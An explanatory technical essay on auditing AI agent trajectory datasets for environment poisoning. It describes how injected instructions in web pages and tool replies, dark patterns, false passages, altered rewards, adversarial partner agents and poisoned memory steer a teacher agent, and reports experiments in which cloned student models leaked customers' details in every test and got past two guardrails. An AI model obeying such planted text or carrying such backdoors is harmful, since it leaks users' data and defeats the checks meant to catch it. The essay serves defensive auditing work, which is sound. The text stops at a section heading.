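# Auditing honestly recorded agent trajectories for adversarial influence from the environment they were collected in

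## What a trajectory dataset records and what honest recording proves

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or software functions, to carry out a task over many steps. Developers often record a capable agent or a person doing thousands of tasks, then train another model to imitate the recordings. An auditor who establishes that nobody forged or altered the recordings can still miss an attack by someone who controlled a web page or tool that the recorded agent used. That person can steer what the agent does, and an accurate recording then carries the steered behaviour into training.

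In a hypothetical run, a user asks a shopping agent to buy an electric kettle for under £40. The agent searches a shop and opens a product page whose specifications include an instruction to send the customer's delivery details to another company. This is a prompt injection, text that an agent obeys as if its user had written it. The agent sends the details, buys the kettle for £34 and reports that it has finished. The logging software stores every page the agent saw and everything it did, in order and without error. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) built working versions of this situation in *Malice in Agentland*, with web pages and tools that misled an agent while its runs were being added to a training set.

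The record of one run is a trajectory. Boisvert and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs,

$$\tau = \{(o_1, a_1), (o_2, a_2), \ldots, (o_T, a_T)\},$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is what it then did, and $T$ is the number of steps. In the kettle run, one of the observations is the product page with the extra line in it, and the action paired with it is the sending of the address. A trajectory is a faithful record if it states truly what the agent observed and did, with nothing added, altered or forged. The kettle trajectory is faithful.

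An observation is the version of the page that reached the agent, which may differ from what a person would see. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, gave their agents a text outline of each page's elements. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, gave theirs screenshots and a shortened web address. An auditor who opens the screenshots in a dataset whose agent read text is looking at something the agent never saw. (Murty and colleagues released both, which helps.)

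### What training does with the record

The agent or person whose runs go into the dataset is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The websites, tools, files, users and other agents that the teacher met along the way make up the collection environment. The plainest way to train the student is behaviour cloning: supervised learning in which the student must produce the recorded action when it receives the recorded observation. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, give the objective for single steps. In the notation above it reads

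$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to action $a$ after observation $o$, and the expectation is an average over the dataset $D$. Training changes $\theta$ to make this loss small. A step's loss is about 4.6 if the student gives the recorded action a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Since a language model writes an action as a string of tokens, the log-probability of the action is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Agents usually need more than the current page, so in practice $o$ also includes the task and the run's history, as in the version of the loss in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025).

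Nothing in the formula refers to what the user wanted. The step that sent off the address and the step that bought the kettle count alike. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats each demonstrated response as "a golden answer" and links the loss to a distance between two policies. For any one observation,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E(\cdot\mid o)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right] = H\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid o)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big),$$

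where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy. The entropy $H$ measures how varied the teacher's own choices are, and training the student cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student chooses exactly as the teacher does. So a student with enough capacity and enough data ends up taking each action as often as the teacher took it after the same observation. If the teacher obeyed the line on the product page nine times in ten, the ideal student does too.

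The collection environment therefore affects the student in two ways. It determines which observations the loss averages over, so a site the teacher visited often weighs more than one it visited once. It also supplies the content the teacher was reacting to. Awadallah and colleagues apply the loss only to the tokens of the agent's thoughts and actions, so the student learns how to respond to a line like the one about delivery details, not to reproduce it. Because those tokens include the teacher's written reasoning, the student also learns to produce the teacher's reasons for responding that way.

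### NNetNav, step by step

Murty and colleagues' pipeline produces such a dataset without any human demonstrator. They ran it on 15 live public websites, including Amazon, BBC News and GitHub, and on five copies of websites that they hosted themselves. One language model, Llama-3.1-70B, is used for every step before the student is trained, with a different prompt for each.

An exploring agent receives a short description of a person who might use the site, but no task, and browses for at most 40 steps. After each action, the pipeline uses a second prompt to compare the page before and after and describe the change in a sentence or two. Every four steps, it uses a labelling prompt to turn those descriptions into an instruction that a user could have given to produce the changes. It then uses a scoring prompt to judge whether the changes fit the instruction. If they do not, the episode ends.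 Otherwise, the pipeline stores the run so far with its new instruction and the exploration continues, so one episode can yield several demonstrations.

The model then repairs each stored run by writing, for each page, the action that would suit the instruction. This is needed because aimless browsing rarely takes the best route to a goal set afterward. The model also predicts the closing action, including an answer to the user if the instruction calls for one. It then attempts each instruction twice more, with the goal given from the start, and the scorer picks the best of the three runs.

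The result was a little over 10,000 demonstrations, or about 100,000 training examples, on which Murty and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate rose from 1% to 16.3% on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted sites, and from 4.4% to 35.2% on WebVoyager, which uses live sites. Each higher figure comes from a model trained on the same kind of site it was tested on. These gains explain why developers accept the method's exposure to the open web. The table lists that exposure by stage.

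| Stage | What the model reads | How outsiders' content gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | The current page, the persona, the run so far | Directly, at every step |
| Describe changes | The page before and after each action | Directly |
| Write an instruction | The descriptions only | Second-hand |
| Score the run | The instruction and the descriptions | Second-hand |
| Rewrite the actions | The stored page, the instruction, earlier actions | Directly |
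| Add the closing action | The last page and the instruction | Directly |
| Fine-tune the student | Stored pages, instructions and actions | Through all of the above |

The two stages that decide what to keep work from a summary instead of the page, and the model that writes the summary may leave out a stray line or an odd action. In the kettle run, the user's instruction came first, so an auditor can compare the actions with it. In NNetNav's exploration runs, a labelling model writes the instruction afterwards to fit the actions. If an exploring agent had sent off somebody's delivery details, the labelling model might well have written an instruction to do so, and the one suspicious step would appear to comply with it.

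The instructions, rewritten actions and closing actions in the finished NNetNav dataset were all produced after the exploration, so the dataset is not strictly a faithful record, even without an attacker. A rewritten action may not be the one that led to the next page in the sequence. An auditor of a dataset like this needs the raw exploration logs as well as the training files, since only the logs record what the agent did on each page.

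Pipelines from 2026 follow the same general plan with different components. Awadallah and colleagues, at Microsoft, start from a task instead of free exploration, use OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the teacher, and add a simulated user who answers the teacher's questions. Three automatic verifiers select runs for training by checking that the agent did the task correctly, worked efficiently, and consulted the user where it should have. Runs from the web pipeline make up 60% of the training mix, and runs on synthetic sites, where the developers control every page, make up about 13%. Most of the student model's training data was therefore still collected on pages that somebody else wrote.

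### True records and wanted behaviour

An auditor may have to find out whether the record of the kettle run is true, whether the developer wanted the behaviour, and what a student will learn from it. Auditors can easily treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others, mostly because they have good tools for checking whether a record is true.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file changes the code. A digital signature shows that the holder of a specific key vouched for the file. In the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend hashes to detect changes to training data in storage or transit, and signatures to authenticate each revision. With hashes, signatures and a log that leaves out no step, an auditor who trusts the logging software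 can be confident that the kettle run happened as recorded.

The file passes all of these checks even though it contains the stolen address. The agencies quote a caution that signed provenance data does not by itself establish whether content is "true", and they list searching for malicious material as a separate step before bringing in a dataset. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) limits its specifications for signed media histories in the same way. Its principles exclude judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad" and allow checks only of whether the claims belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with.

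Whether the developer wanted the behaviour depends on the user's request, the developer's rules and some view of what a shopping agent may do with an address, none of which is in the file. A complete log helps because it shows the line and the action together, but a reader still has to compare them with the request. A false record can also be harmless and wanted. NNetNav's rewritten actions are not what the agent did, and the developers wanted them for that reason. Awadallah and colleagues remark that "a correct trajectory is not automatically a good training example". They are referring to redundant clicks, which a student model would copy as readily as useful ones, but the remark also applies to the kettle run.

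Determining what a student will learn from a record is harder still, because that also depends on the other records, the model and the training. Boisvert and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. They mixed samples they had altered into about 4,000 clean ones. Adding 40 had no effect, while adding 100 produced a backdoor that fired in 97% of tests. The individual samples were equally bad in both cases, so an auditor who reads one can say that it is unwanted, but not whether it will matter.

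### Environment poisoning and its neighbours

Environment poisoning means shaping the collection environment so that honestly recorded runs teach the student a behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker can do this through a page, a tool or anything else the teacher will encounter, without touching the dataset.

In direct data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters the training records themselves. In one test of this attack, Boisvert and colleagues copied clean pairs of observation and action, added a trigger to the observation and replaced the action with a harmful one. The resulting record is false because no agent ever behaved that way. If the collecting machine had signed the original at the time, checking the signature would expose the change. But an attacker who poses as a data supplier can forge a trajectory and then sign it, and the signature will be valid. Even an honest signer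 at the point of collection can't protect against environment poisoning, because the records it produces are accurate.

A one-off prompt injection may use the same words on the same page as environment poisoning, but if nobody trains on the run, its effect on the agent ends there. The address has still leaked, but the agent's parameters are unchanged, so the next customer's agent is unaffected. If the run enters a training set, the student may carry the behaviour into every later deployment. Boisvert and colleagues found that students obeyed the injected text far more often after such training than before. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that work by changing the model's parameters and excludes those that act only through prompts or retrieved content. Environment poisoning starts as content the agent reads and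 later changes the student's parameters, which may be part of why it is easy to overlook.

The environment can influence a student without an injected instruction. A shop that always lists one brand first could teach the student to prefer that brand, even if no line on any page looked objectionable to a reader. Murty and colleagues warn that training on live sites can reinforce the biases of web content, which is the same mechanism without an attacker.

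### Some causal vocabulary

The account of the kettle run above describes the agent as *obeying* the line, but the record alone cannot support that claim. The trajectory shows only that the agent read the line and then sent the address. Perhaps it would have sent the address anyway, because the shop's checkout normally works that way. The agent's written reasoning might mention the line, but that reasoning is also the agent's output and could be wrong about the cause. Telling these possibilities apart takes a few terms from the study of cause and effect.

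A causal graph is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to their effects, such as from rain to wet pavement and from wet pavement to people slipping. In a graph of an agent's behaviour, many arrows point to each action. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, concludes that the model, its interface, the software that manages its context, the runtime and the environment jointly shape behaviour. Some of these causes leave no trace in the trajectory, but an auditor still has to include them in the graph.

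A confounder is a common cause of two quantities, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. In a shopping dataset, a holiday sale might put a banner on the page and also cut the price of one kettle. The teacher then buys that kettle whenever the banner is up because the price is lower, but a reader of the records could easily conclude that the banner caused the purchases.

Selection bias is the distortion that arises when what happened in a case affects whether anyone gets to see it. A café that surveys only its regulars will find that nearly everybody likes the coffee, because the people who disliked it have stopped coming. Agent datasets are open to this bias by design. For *Weblica* (2026), a set of training environments for web agents, a model judge decided which of the teacher's runs had succeeded, and only those 51,700 runs went into the fine-tuning data. Someone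 who has only the dataset cannot see what the teacher did in the other runs.

Intervening on a quantity means setting its value from outside instead of observing it. A falling barometer is associated with rain, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. For the kettle run, the intervention would be to remove the line from the page, leave everything else unchanged, and have the same agent shop again several times, since agents do not act identically each time. If the agent stops sending the address, the line was a cause. The original recording, however complete, contains only runs in which the line was present.

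## List who could shape the collection environment, and by what route

Rerunning the kettle purchase without the injected line would show whether the line was a cause, but an auditor would only try this if they already suspected the line. An audit therefore starts by listing every site, tool, file store, simulated user and other agent that the teacher interacted with, along with who controlled each one at the time of recording and what that party could change.

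A single website usually has several controllers. If the kettle run also involved a price-comparison tool and a simulated user, its list might look like this.

| What the teacher met | Who controlled it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Product page | The seller | Description, specifications, photos |
| Reviews | Any customer | Text and star ratings |
| Search results and checkout | The shop's operator | Ranking, prices, layout, default options, where each button leads |
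| Advertisements | Advertisers | Text and images in the slots they bought |
| Price-comparison tool | Its maker, and anyone whose data it gathers | Its replies and its own description |
| Simulated user | The developer, and the supplier of the model behind it | Answers to the agent's questions |

Most outsiders fall in the top two rows. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) plants adversarial content in copies of six sites, including Amazon and Gmail. It concentrates on text because attackers on real platforms typically control only what users can edit. Control over a tool's replies is harder to get. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, judge it most feasible where agents choose third-party tools by their descriptions, or where a searchable document store accepts contributions from users. They rate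 it moderately feasible through search rankings and less feasible in closed systems that call only fixed services. An auditor with limited time could work through the list in that order.

The list has to describe the environment as it was during collection. Sellers edit their pages, and *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues) points out that a server can recognise a visiting agent and send it content that people never receive. Opening the same address in a browser a month later therefore can't rule anyone out, and the stored observations are better evidence of what the agent saw.

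Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort adversarial content into six classes by what it targets: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the joint behaviour of many agents, or the human overseer. Their classes are useful for checking the list below for gaps. But an auditor usually knows who could edit a page long before knowing which part of the agent the edit affected, so the five routes in the list are grouped by what the outsider changes: instructions in text, the interface, the facts, the consequences of actions, or the behaviour of another agent.

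### Instructions in observed text

The line on the kettle page works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's contents as text in the same context, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry the user's authority.

Franklin and colleagues compile several measurements of how often injected instructions work. In WASP, a benchmark for web agents, simple human-written injections took partial control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios, although the agents completed the attacker's whole goal far less often. On 280 static web pages, instructions placed in the page code altered models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. In simulated banking tasks, agents emailed personal details to an attacker about 20% of the time. These rates come from different models, tasks and attackers, so they don't predict how often a particular teacher obeyed injected instructions.

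The gap between partial and full control in WASP matters more in an audit than in a security test. A security team may count a half-finished hijack as a near miss. But if the teacher followed the attacker's link and then stopped, the training set still contains a step in which it obeyed the injected text, and behaviour cloning learns from individual steps. Boisvert and colleagues' training experiment, covered in its own section below, used pages and tools of this kind.

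This route leaves the clearest trace. If the log records exactly what the agent received, the instruction and the action are in the same file, often a step apart. The trace weakens when agents divide the work. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026), a survey, notes that one malicious page can also affect agents that use summaries, extracted data or delegated subtasks from the agent that read it. The trajectory of the agent that finally acts may then contain the request but not the page it came from.

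Many of the resulting actions look obviously wrong, such as sending a customer's address to an unknown company. But an injected instruction to prefer one seller's kettle leads to a purchase that looks ordinary.

### Interfaces that steer without instructing

A shop can influence an agent without giving it instructions by using dark patterns. These are interface designs that mislead users into choices they did not intend, such as a checkout page with the warranty box already ticked.

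*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) measured the effect of dark patterns on agents in 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on archived copies of real ones. In a typical task, the user wants a bouquet for under $30 and the site has preselected premium shipping. An agent can always avoid the pattern and finish the task. Each agent attempted every task ten times, with at most 15 steps per attempt.

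On the generated sites, four models running in a simple agent program reached the unwanted outcome in 71–79% of attempts, and two specialised agents did so in 68% and 60%. On the real sites, all six did so in 55–71% of attempts. People fell for the patterns 31% of the time on the generated sites and 33% on the real ones.

Cuvin and colleagues also built a version of each generated task without the pattern. In these versions, the unwanted outcome never occurred, and the agents succeeded in at least 98.7% of attempts. Removing the pattern is an intervention in the sense of the last section, so the patterns caused the behaviour on the generated sites. Nobody could remove the patterns from the real sites in the same way.

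The rates come from a deliberately hard set of tasks, because the researchers let an agent try each generated site and used the result to strengthen the pattern. They also found that larger models and longer reasoning were associated with more susceptibility, which would be a problem for developers who pick the strongest available teacher. In their main comparison, however, GPT-5 fell for slightly fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o.

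In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) wrote 123 dark patterns of nine types and used a browser extension to insert them into 55 live consumer websites. They gave five agents 313 tasks and gave each of 29 people a sample of those tasks. Both groups avoided guilt-inducing wording, fake popularity claims and two other types more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time.

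Popularity claims steered agents in 60–94% of attempts in DECEPTICON, but far less often in SusBench. One likely reason is that the SusBench example puts a plain "No, thanks" button beside the offer, while Cuvin and colleagues had made the DECEPTICON pages harder for an agent to handle. If so, an auditor can learn little from a pattern's name and needs the actual page as part of the evidence.

Websites can influence human demonstrations too, though developers sometimes treat these as a cleaner alternative to an agent's runs. Guo and colleagues' participants were young, well educated and shopped online at least weekly, and they still left the boxes ticked. Before learning the purpose of the study, 25 of the 29 said they believed the patterns came from the websites themselves. Someone who considers such patterns normal won't avoid all of them while recording demonstrations or think to report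 them afterwards.

The trace is hard to read because the fault is often something the teacher failed to do. Suppose a pre-ticked box at checkout adds a £5 warranty to the £34 kettle. The total is £39, still under the user's limit, and the log shows the agent pressing the buy button, as it should. A careful reader could find the ticked box in the observation, but no action corresponds to it. A fee that appears only after a click the teacher never made is even harder to find, because no observation in the trajectory contains it.

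If a shop's web page has a warranty box ticked by default, the owner probably wanted to sell warranties and had never heard of the dataset. A student model trained on the recorded runs still learns to leave the box ticked, so the auditor should list such pages without waiting for proof of an attacker.

### False information

A false statement in the environment can mislead the teacher without any instruction or layout trick. For example, a listing gives the wrong capacity for a kettle, or a search tool returns an invented review. The teacher then acts sensibly on what it has read.

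Zhan and colleagues tested this with a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the replies on their way back. They ran five agents more than 11,000 times. In one set of experiments, the agents had to judge 150 factual claims using ten retrieved passages, of which the researchers replaced one, three or five with false material. They scored the results with a drift rate,

$$DR = \Pr\left(r \neq y \mid r \neq \bot\right),$$

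where $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the correct one and $\bot$ means that the agent declined to answer. The measure therefore leaves out agents that recognised the uncertainty and abstained.

Without interference, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. One false passage in ten raised the rate to 40.2%, three to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, so an attacker does not need to dominate the search results. With one false passage, the error rate varied widely between agents, from 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 71% for Qwen2.5-72B. All five models date from 2024, and a dataset collected with a newer teacher could show very different rates.

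The style of the false passages also mattered, in a way the researchers had not expected. Text in the flat tone of a news agency misled the agents in 54.8% of cases, against 42.4% for formal text full of citations and 36.9% for rumour. An auditor who searches a dataset for suspiciously insistent language would tend to miss the passages most likely to mislead.

False information can also change where an agent goes. In another set of experiments, Zhan and colleagues added invented papers to a network of real academic citations and linked them in loops. GPT-4o entered a loop in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama-3-70B did so in only 5.6%, but it hardly ever followed citations. Only eight of its runs explored enough to count as a test, and it entered the loop in seven of them. Likewise, an auditor can't conclude that a teacher can resist a compromised tool if the teacher seldom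 consulted one.

In this case the record contains the false statement but no indication that it is false. If the collecting machine signed what it received, the signature will still be valid. To detect the falsehood, the auditor must compare the statement with a source outside the dataset, such as the manufacturer's specifications or the tool maker's own logs. The agent's action will look right because it follows from what the agent read. If the teacher's reasoning or final answer repeats the falsehood, the student learns to repeat it too.

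### Changed consequences

An outsider can influence an agent by changing what happens after each action, even while every statement on the page stays accurate. A shop might make its comparison page hang, or raise a price whenever a visitor returns from comparing. An agent that learns from these results will gradually stop comparing.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, worked out the mathematics for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The original environment $\overline{M}$ has a reward $\overline{R}(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and a probability $\overline{P}(s,a,s')$ of moving to state $s'$ afterwards. The attacker picks a target policy $\pi_\dagger$, a rule that gives the action the attacker wants in each state, and looks for the smallest change that makes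 it the best policy. In the extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker may change rewards and transitions together:

$$\min_{\widehat{R},\,\widehat{P}} \left( \sum_{s,a} \Big( C_r \big|\widehat{R}(s,a) - \overline{R}(s,a)\big| + C_p \sum_{s'} \big|\widehat{P}(s,a,s') - \overline{P}(s,a,s')\big| \Big)^{p} \right)^{1/p}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \rho(\pi_\dagger, \widehat{M}) \ge \rho(\pi, \widehat{M}) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \neq \pi_\dagger .$$

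Hats mark quantities in the altered environment, and $\rho$ is a policy's long-run average reward (or its discounted reward, if the learner gives earlier rewards more weight). The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ set the attacker's penalty for each kind of change. With $p=1$ the penalty adds up all the changes, while a very large $p$ makes it depend almost entirely on the biggest one. The margin $\epsilon$ ensures that the target policy clearly outperforms the others.

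In a toy case with one state and two actions, a shopping agent earns an average reward of 1.0 for comparing offers and 0.8 for buying the first one listed. An attacker wants the agent to buy the first offer, and wants the reward for doing so to be 0.1 higher than the reward for comparing. It is now 0.2 lower, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.3. The attacker could lower only the reward for comparing, to 0.7, or could change each reward by 0.15, lowering the one for comparing to 0.85 and raising the one for buying the first offer to 0.95.

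The version of the attack that leaves the reward for the wanted action unchanged matters most for an audit. Once the agent has settled on buying the first offer, it no longer meets the altered reward, and its runs look exactly like runs in a shop nobody has tampered with. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend this version against agents that learn as they go, because the average size of the attacker's changes then falls towards zero. Their simulations, in an environment with four states and two actions, supported this.

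The attack can always succeed if the attacker can change rewards by as much as necessary, but it may fail if the attacker can change only transitions. For instance, if every state gives the same reward, it makes no difference where an action leads. Rakhsha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original rewards and transitions, but a seller on a live website would not know them.

Altered consequences cannot act directly on a cloned student, because the behaviour-cloning loss contains no reward. They can affect the student only through a teacher that adapted to the altered environment before or during the recording. Such a teacher could be a model trained there by reinforcement learning, an agent that keeps notes between runs, or a person who has learned over several weeks that the comparison page never loads. If the teacher was a fixed model without memory, the auditor can ignore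 this kind of adaptation. An outsider may still have controlled which runs succeeded, which a later section covers.

If the teacher did adapt, the trajectory shows only the consequences of the actions it took, not those it had learned to avoid. To find out what comparing would have led to, the auditor needs the teacher's training history or access to the environment.

### Other agents

The owner of another agent in the environment can change the consequences of the teacher's actions by changing how that agent behaves. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A learner earns 1 for matching its partner's choice of $a$ or $b$, 0 for a mismatch, and $r$ for doing nothing. If the partner always picks $a$, the learner does too. To make the learner do nothing, an attacker who controls the partner can have it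 choose at random. Choosing $a$ or $b$ then earns the learner 0.5 on average, so doing nothing is better by a margin $\epsilon$ only if $r \ge 0.5 + \epsilon$. The attacker can therefore succeed with a margin of up to 0.1 when $r = 0.6$, but no partner behaviour is enough when $r = 0.4$.

An attacker who works through another agent is therefore weaker than one who sets rewards directly. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also note that the attacker can run the altered partner while someone collects data for later training, which is the situation that concerns an auditor.

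*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can influence a learner through legal moves alone. Its attack, SCAB, targets developers who download a ready-made opponent to train against. The opponent can't alter the learner's observations, rewards or parameters. It usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a fixed pattern of legal moves. If the learner answers with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner collects the reward and comes to associate the pattern with the answer.

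The opponent began its pattern with a probability of 3%, which Liu and colleagues describe as 3% data corruption. The resulting backdoor fired in 91.3% of tests in the video game Boxing, the highest rate among twelve combinations of game, learning algorithm and network. The lowest was 31.4%. Only four combinations exceeded 80%, and all four used networks that carry information forward over many steps. Further training against normal opponents helped only a little, reducing one of the backdoor's success rates from 83.2% to 69.5%.

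Liu and colleagues report that a developer would struggle to notice the attack in training statistics. But in one of their experiments, on a version of Pong, the learner's average training score was 19.4 without the attack and 15.8 with it, a difference that a developer with a clean run for comparison might have questioned.

These learners were maximising reward rather than copying a teacher. The closest evidence on imitation is the same paper's comparison with BACKDOORL, an older attack in which the attacker builds the victim by imitation learning from a dataset the attacker made. With backdoor-related trajectories limited to 3% of the data, the trigger worked 93.6% of the time in Boxing. So a student can learn this sort of behaviour by copying if the recorded runs contain both the trigger pattern and the response to it. Runs that a compromised teacher recorded against ordinary opponents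 would contain few examples of either.

In a negotiation between language-model agents, the seller's agent could give a discount whenever the buyer's agent reveals its budget. A buyer's agent that learns from results would start revealing budgets, and its recorded negotiations would look successful. Each of the seller's messages would be polite and permitted, so an auditor would have to compare many negotiations to notice that the discounts follow the disclosures.

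### Influence that persists in memory

Some agents store their past runs and retrieve the relevant ones when a new task begins. An influenced trajectory can then persist in the teacher's memory as well as in the training set, and through memory it can affect runs on sites the attacker never controlled.

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called eTAMP, short for environment-injected trajectory-based agent memory poisoning. An agent reads a page containing a planted instruction during one task. Later it starts a related task on a different website, with the earlier run in its context, and follows the instruction. The researchers tested about 280 such pairs of tasks on copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a classified-ads site.

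The highest success rates in the later task were 32.5% for GPT-5-mini, 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed below 1%. The researchers supplied earlier runs containing the instruction in the agent's context, so these rates don't account for the chance that the agent would never have stored or retrieved a poisoned run.

GPT-5-mini reached 32.5% only when the researchers made the later website unreliable by dropping clicks, reversing the scroll direction and garbling typed text. With the same type of instruction on a working site, its rate was 3.6%. Some of the increase may come from longer runs, since the agent took about 18 steps instead of 8 and a single bad action at any step counted as a success for the attack, but runs twice as long would hardly explain a ninefold rise. An auditor has a reason to look first at runs where the teacher had to work on slow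 or broken sites.

Zou and colleagues checked four models and found that the attack almost never triggered during the earlier task, with no more than one or two premature actions in about 280 tasks. The trajectory containing the instruction therefore shows normal behaviour, and the bad action appears in a later trajectory from a site where nothing was wrong. An auditor who judges each trajectory by itself could pass the first and fail to explain the second.

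The two files may be many sessions apart. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, introduces poison through one tool result and follows the agent through chains of up to 60 sessions. Untrusted input can also reach memory without the agent saving whole pages. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which it can get there.

The auditor's list needs a row for the teacher's memory that lists every source that contributed to it since it was last empty, including runs the developer never meant to train on. The log must also include any text the agent retrieved. Developers can avoid most of this work by starting every recorded run with an empty memory.

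### The routes compared

| Route | Who controls it | What the record shows | Does the action look wrong taken alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in observed text | Sellers, reviewers, email senders, tool makers | The instruction and the action, if the log holds exactly what the agent received | Often, unless the instruction asks for something ordinary |
| Interface design | The site's operator | The page and its default options, but not information the teacher never opened | Seldom; the fault is often a missing action |
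| False information | Authors of pages and documents, tool makers, people who influence search rankings | The statement, but not that it is false | No; it fits what the teacher read |
| Changed consequences | Whoever runs the site or the teacher's training environment | The results of the actions taken, but not of those the teacher learned to avoid | Usually not |
| Other agents | Whoever built or runs them | Permitted moves or messages and the teacher's answers | Seldom; the pattern appears only across many runs |
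| Any of these, through memory | Anyone whose content the teacher met in an earlier run | The action, and its source only if the log includes retrieved memories | As for the original route, but the cause is in another file |

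## A measured case: web pages and tools that misled the collecting agent

Boisvert and colleagues (ACM CAIS, May 2026) measured how a teacher model's compliance with injected text passes to a student model. They planted instructions in web pages and a tool's replies, had the teacher collect runs in that environment, trained smaller models on those runs, and counted how often the new models leaked their users' data. The paper also reports many experiments in direct data poisoning, which supply most of its figures on the amount of poisoned data, model size and further training. An auditor who quotes those figures as results about environment poisoning would overstate what the paper showed.

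### The compromised tool and the compromised pages

The tool experiment used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated business by calling software tools. In the retail version, customers ask for things like an exchange or a change of address. The attacker controls one tool, which looks like an ordinary compliance logger. The tool's reply includes an instruction to send the customer's personal details to a remote server. The teacher treats the instruction as a company requirement and sends the details.

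The researchers generated their τ-Bench runs with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct as the agent and GPT-4o as the customer. For the clean dataset, they ran 500 training tasks ten times each and kept only the runs that completed the task. This filter does not stop the attack, because the agent still completes the customer's exchange after the leak. The compromised dataset had about 4,000 samples, and 200 of them (5%) contained the leak.

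The web experiment used WebArena, the benchmark of self-hosted sites on which Murty and colleagues tested NNetNav. Boisvert and colleagues followed the NNetNav method to collect runs, but added text to the pages that was invisible to human viewers. It told agents to send their current goal to an outside address before continuing. The researchers made this possible by extending the agent's set of actions to include calling an outside program directly. An agent limited to clicking and typing would have needed another way to leak the goal, so an auditor should know which actions the teacher could take before judging how much harm an injected line could do.

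NNetNav scores runs twice, once during exploration and once when picking the best attempt, and both steps check only whether the agent accomplished its instruction. Sending a message to an outside server can leave the page unchanged, so a run that leaked the goal could pass both checks. The finished dataset had about 54,000 samples, and 1,242 of them (2.3%) were poisoned.

The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the retail data and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the web data. They tested the retail student on 115 tasks, three times each, and the web student on 165 tasks, twice each. During the tests, they showed each student the same injected text that the teacher had read. They counted an attack as successful only if the student made the leaking call to the attacker's address.

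### What the students did

The table gives task success rates and attack success rates together with those of two comparison models, as far as the paper reports them.

| Model tested | Retail tasks completed | Retail attacks succeeded | Web tasks completed | Web attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 22.6% | 17% | 0.6% | 41% |
| Student trained on clean runs | 41.7% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
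| Student trained on runs from the compromised environment | 43.8% | 100% | 16.3% | 91.65% |

The retail student leaked the customer's details in every test run. It also completed nearly twice as many tasks as before training, and the web student went from completing almost none to about one in six. Boisvert and colleagues stress this improvement because a developer who sees it has a reason to keep the data.

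The improvement came from the ordinary runs, though, and clean data would have produced it too. The retail student trained on clean runs completed 41.7% of its tasks, two points fewer than the poisoned one. Each rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points and the difference has one of about 3.8, so the two students are indistinguishable on this measure. (These errors match a calculation that treats all 345 test runs as independent, so they leave out variation from retraining the student.) The web comparison is only rough, because Murty and colleagues' Llama student, which learned from runs without an attack, completed 16.3% of tasks on the full benchmark, while Boisvert and colleagues used a smaller selection. In both settings, a developer who tracked only task success would have noticed nothing wrong.

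The researchers also tested two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, while the students were working. A guardrail is a model or program that checks what another model reads and writes, and these two stopped the task whenever they flagged something. The retail attack still succeeded every time with either one running. On the web, the attack success rate was 91.65% without a guardrail, 84.55% with LlamaFirewall, and 92.73% with Granite Guardian.

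### Whether this is only prompt injection

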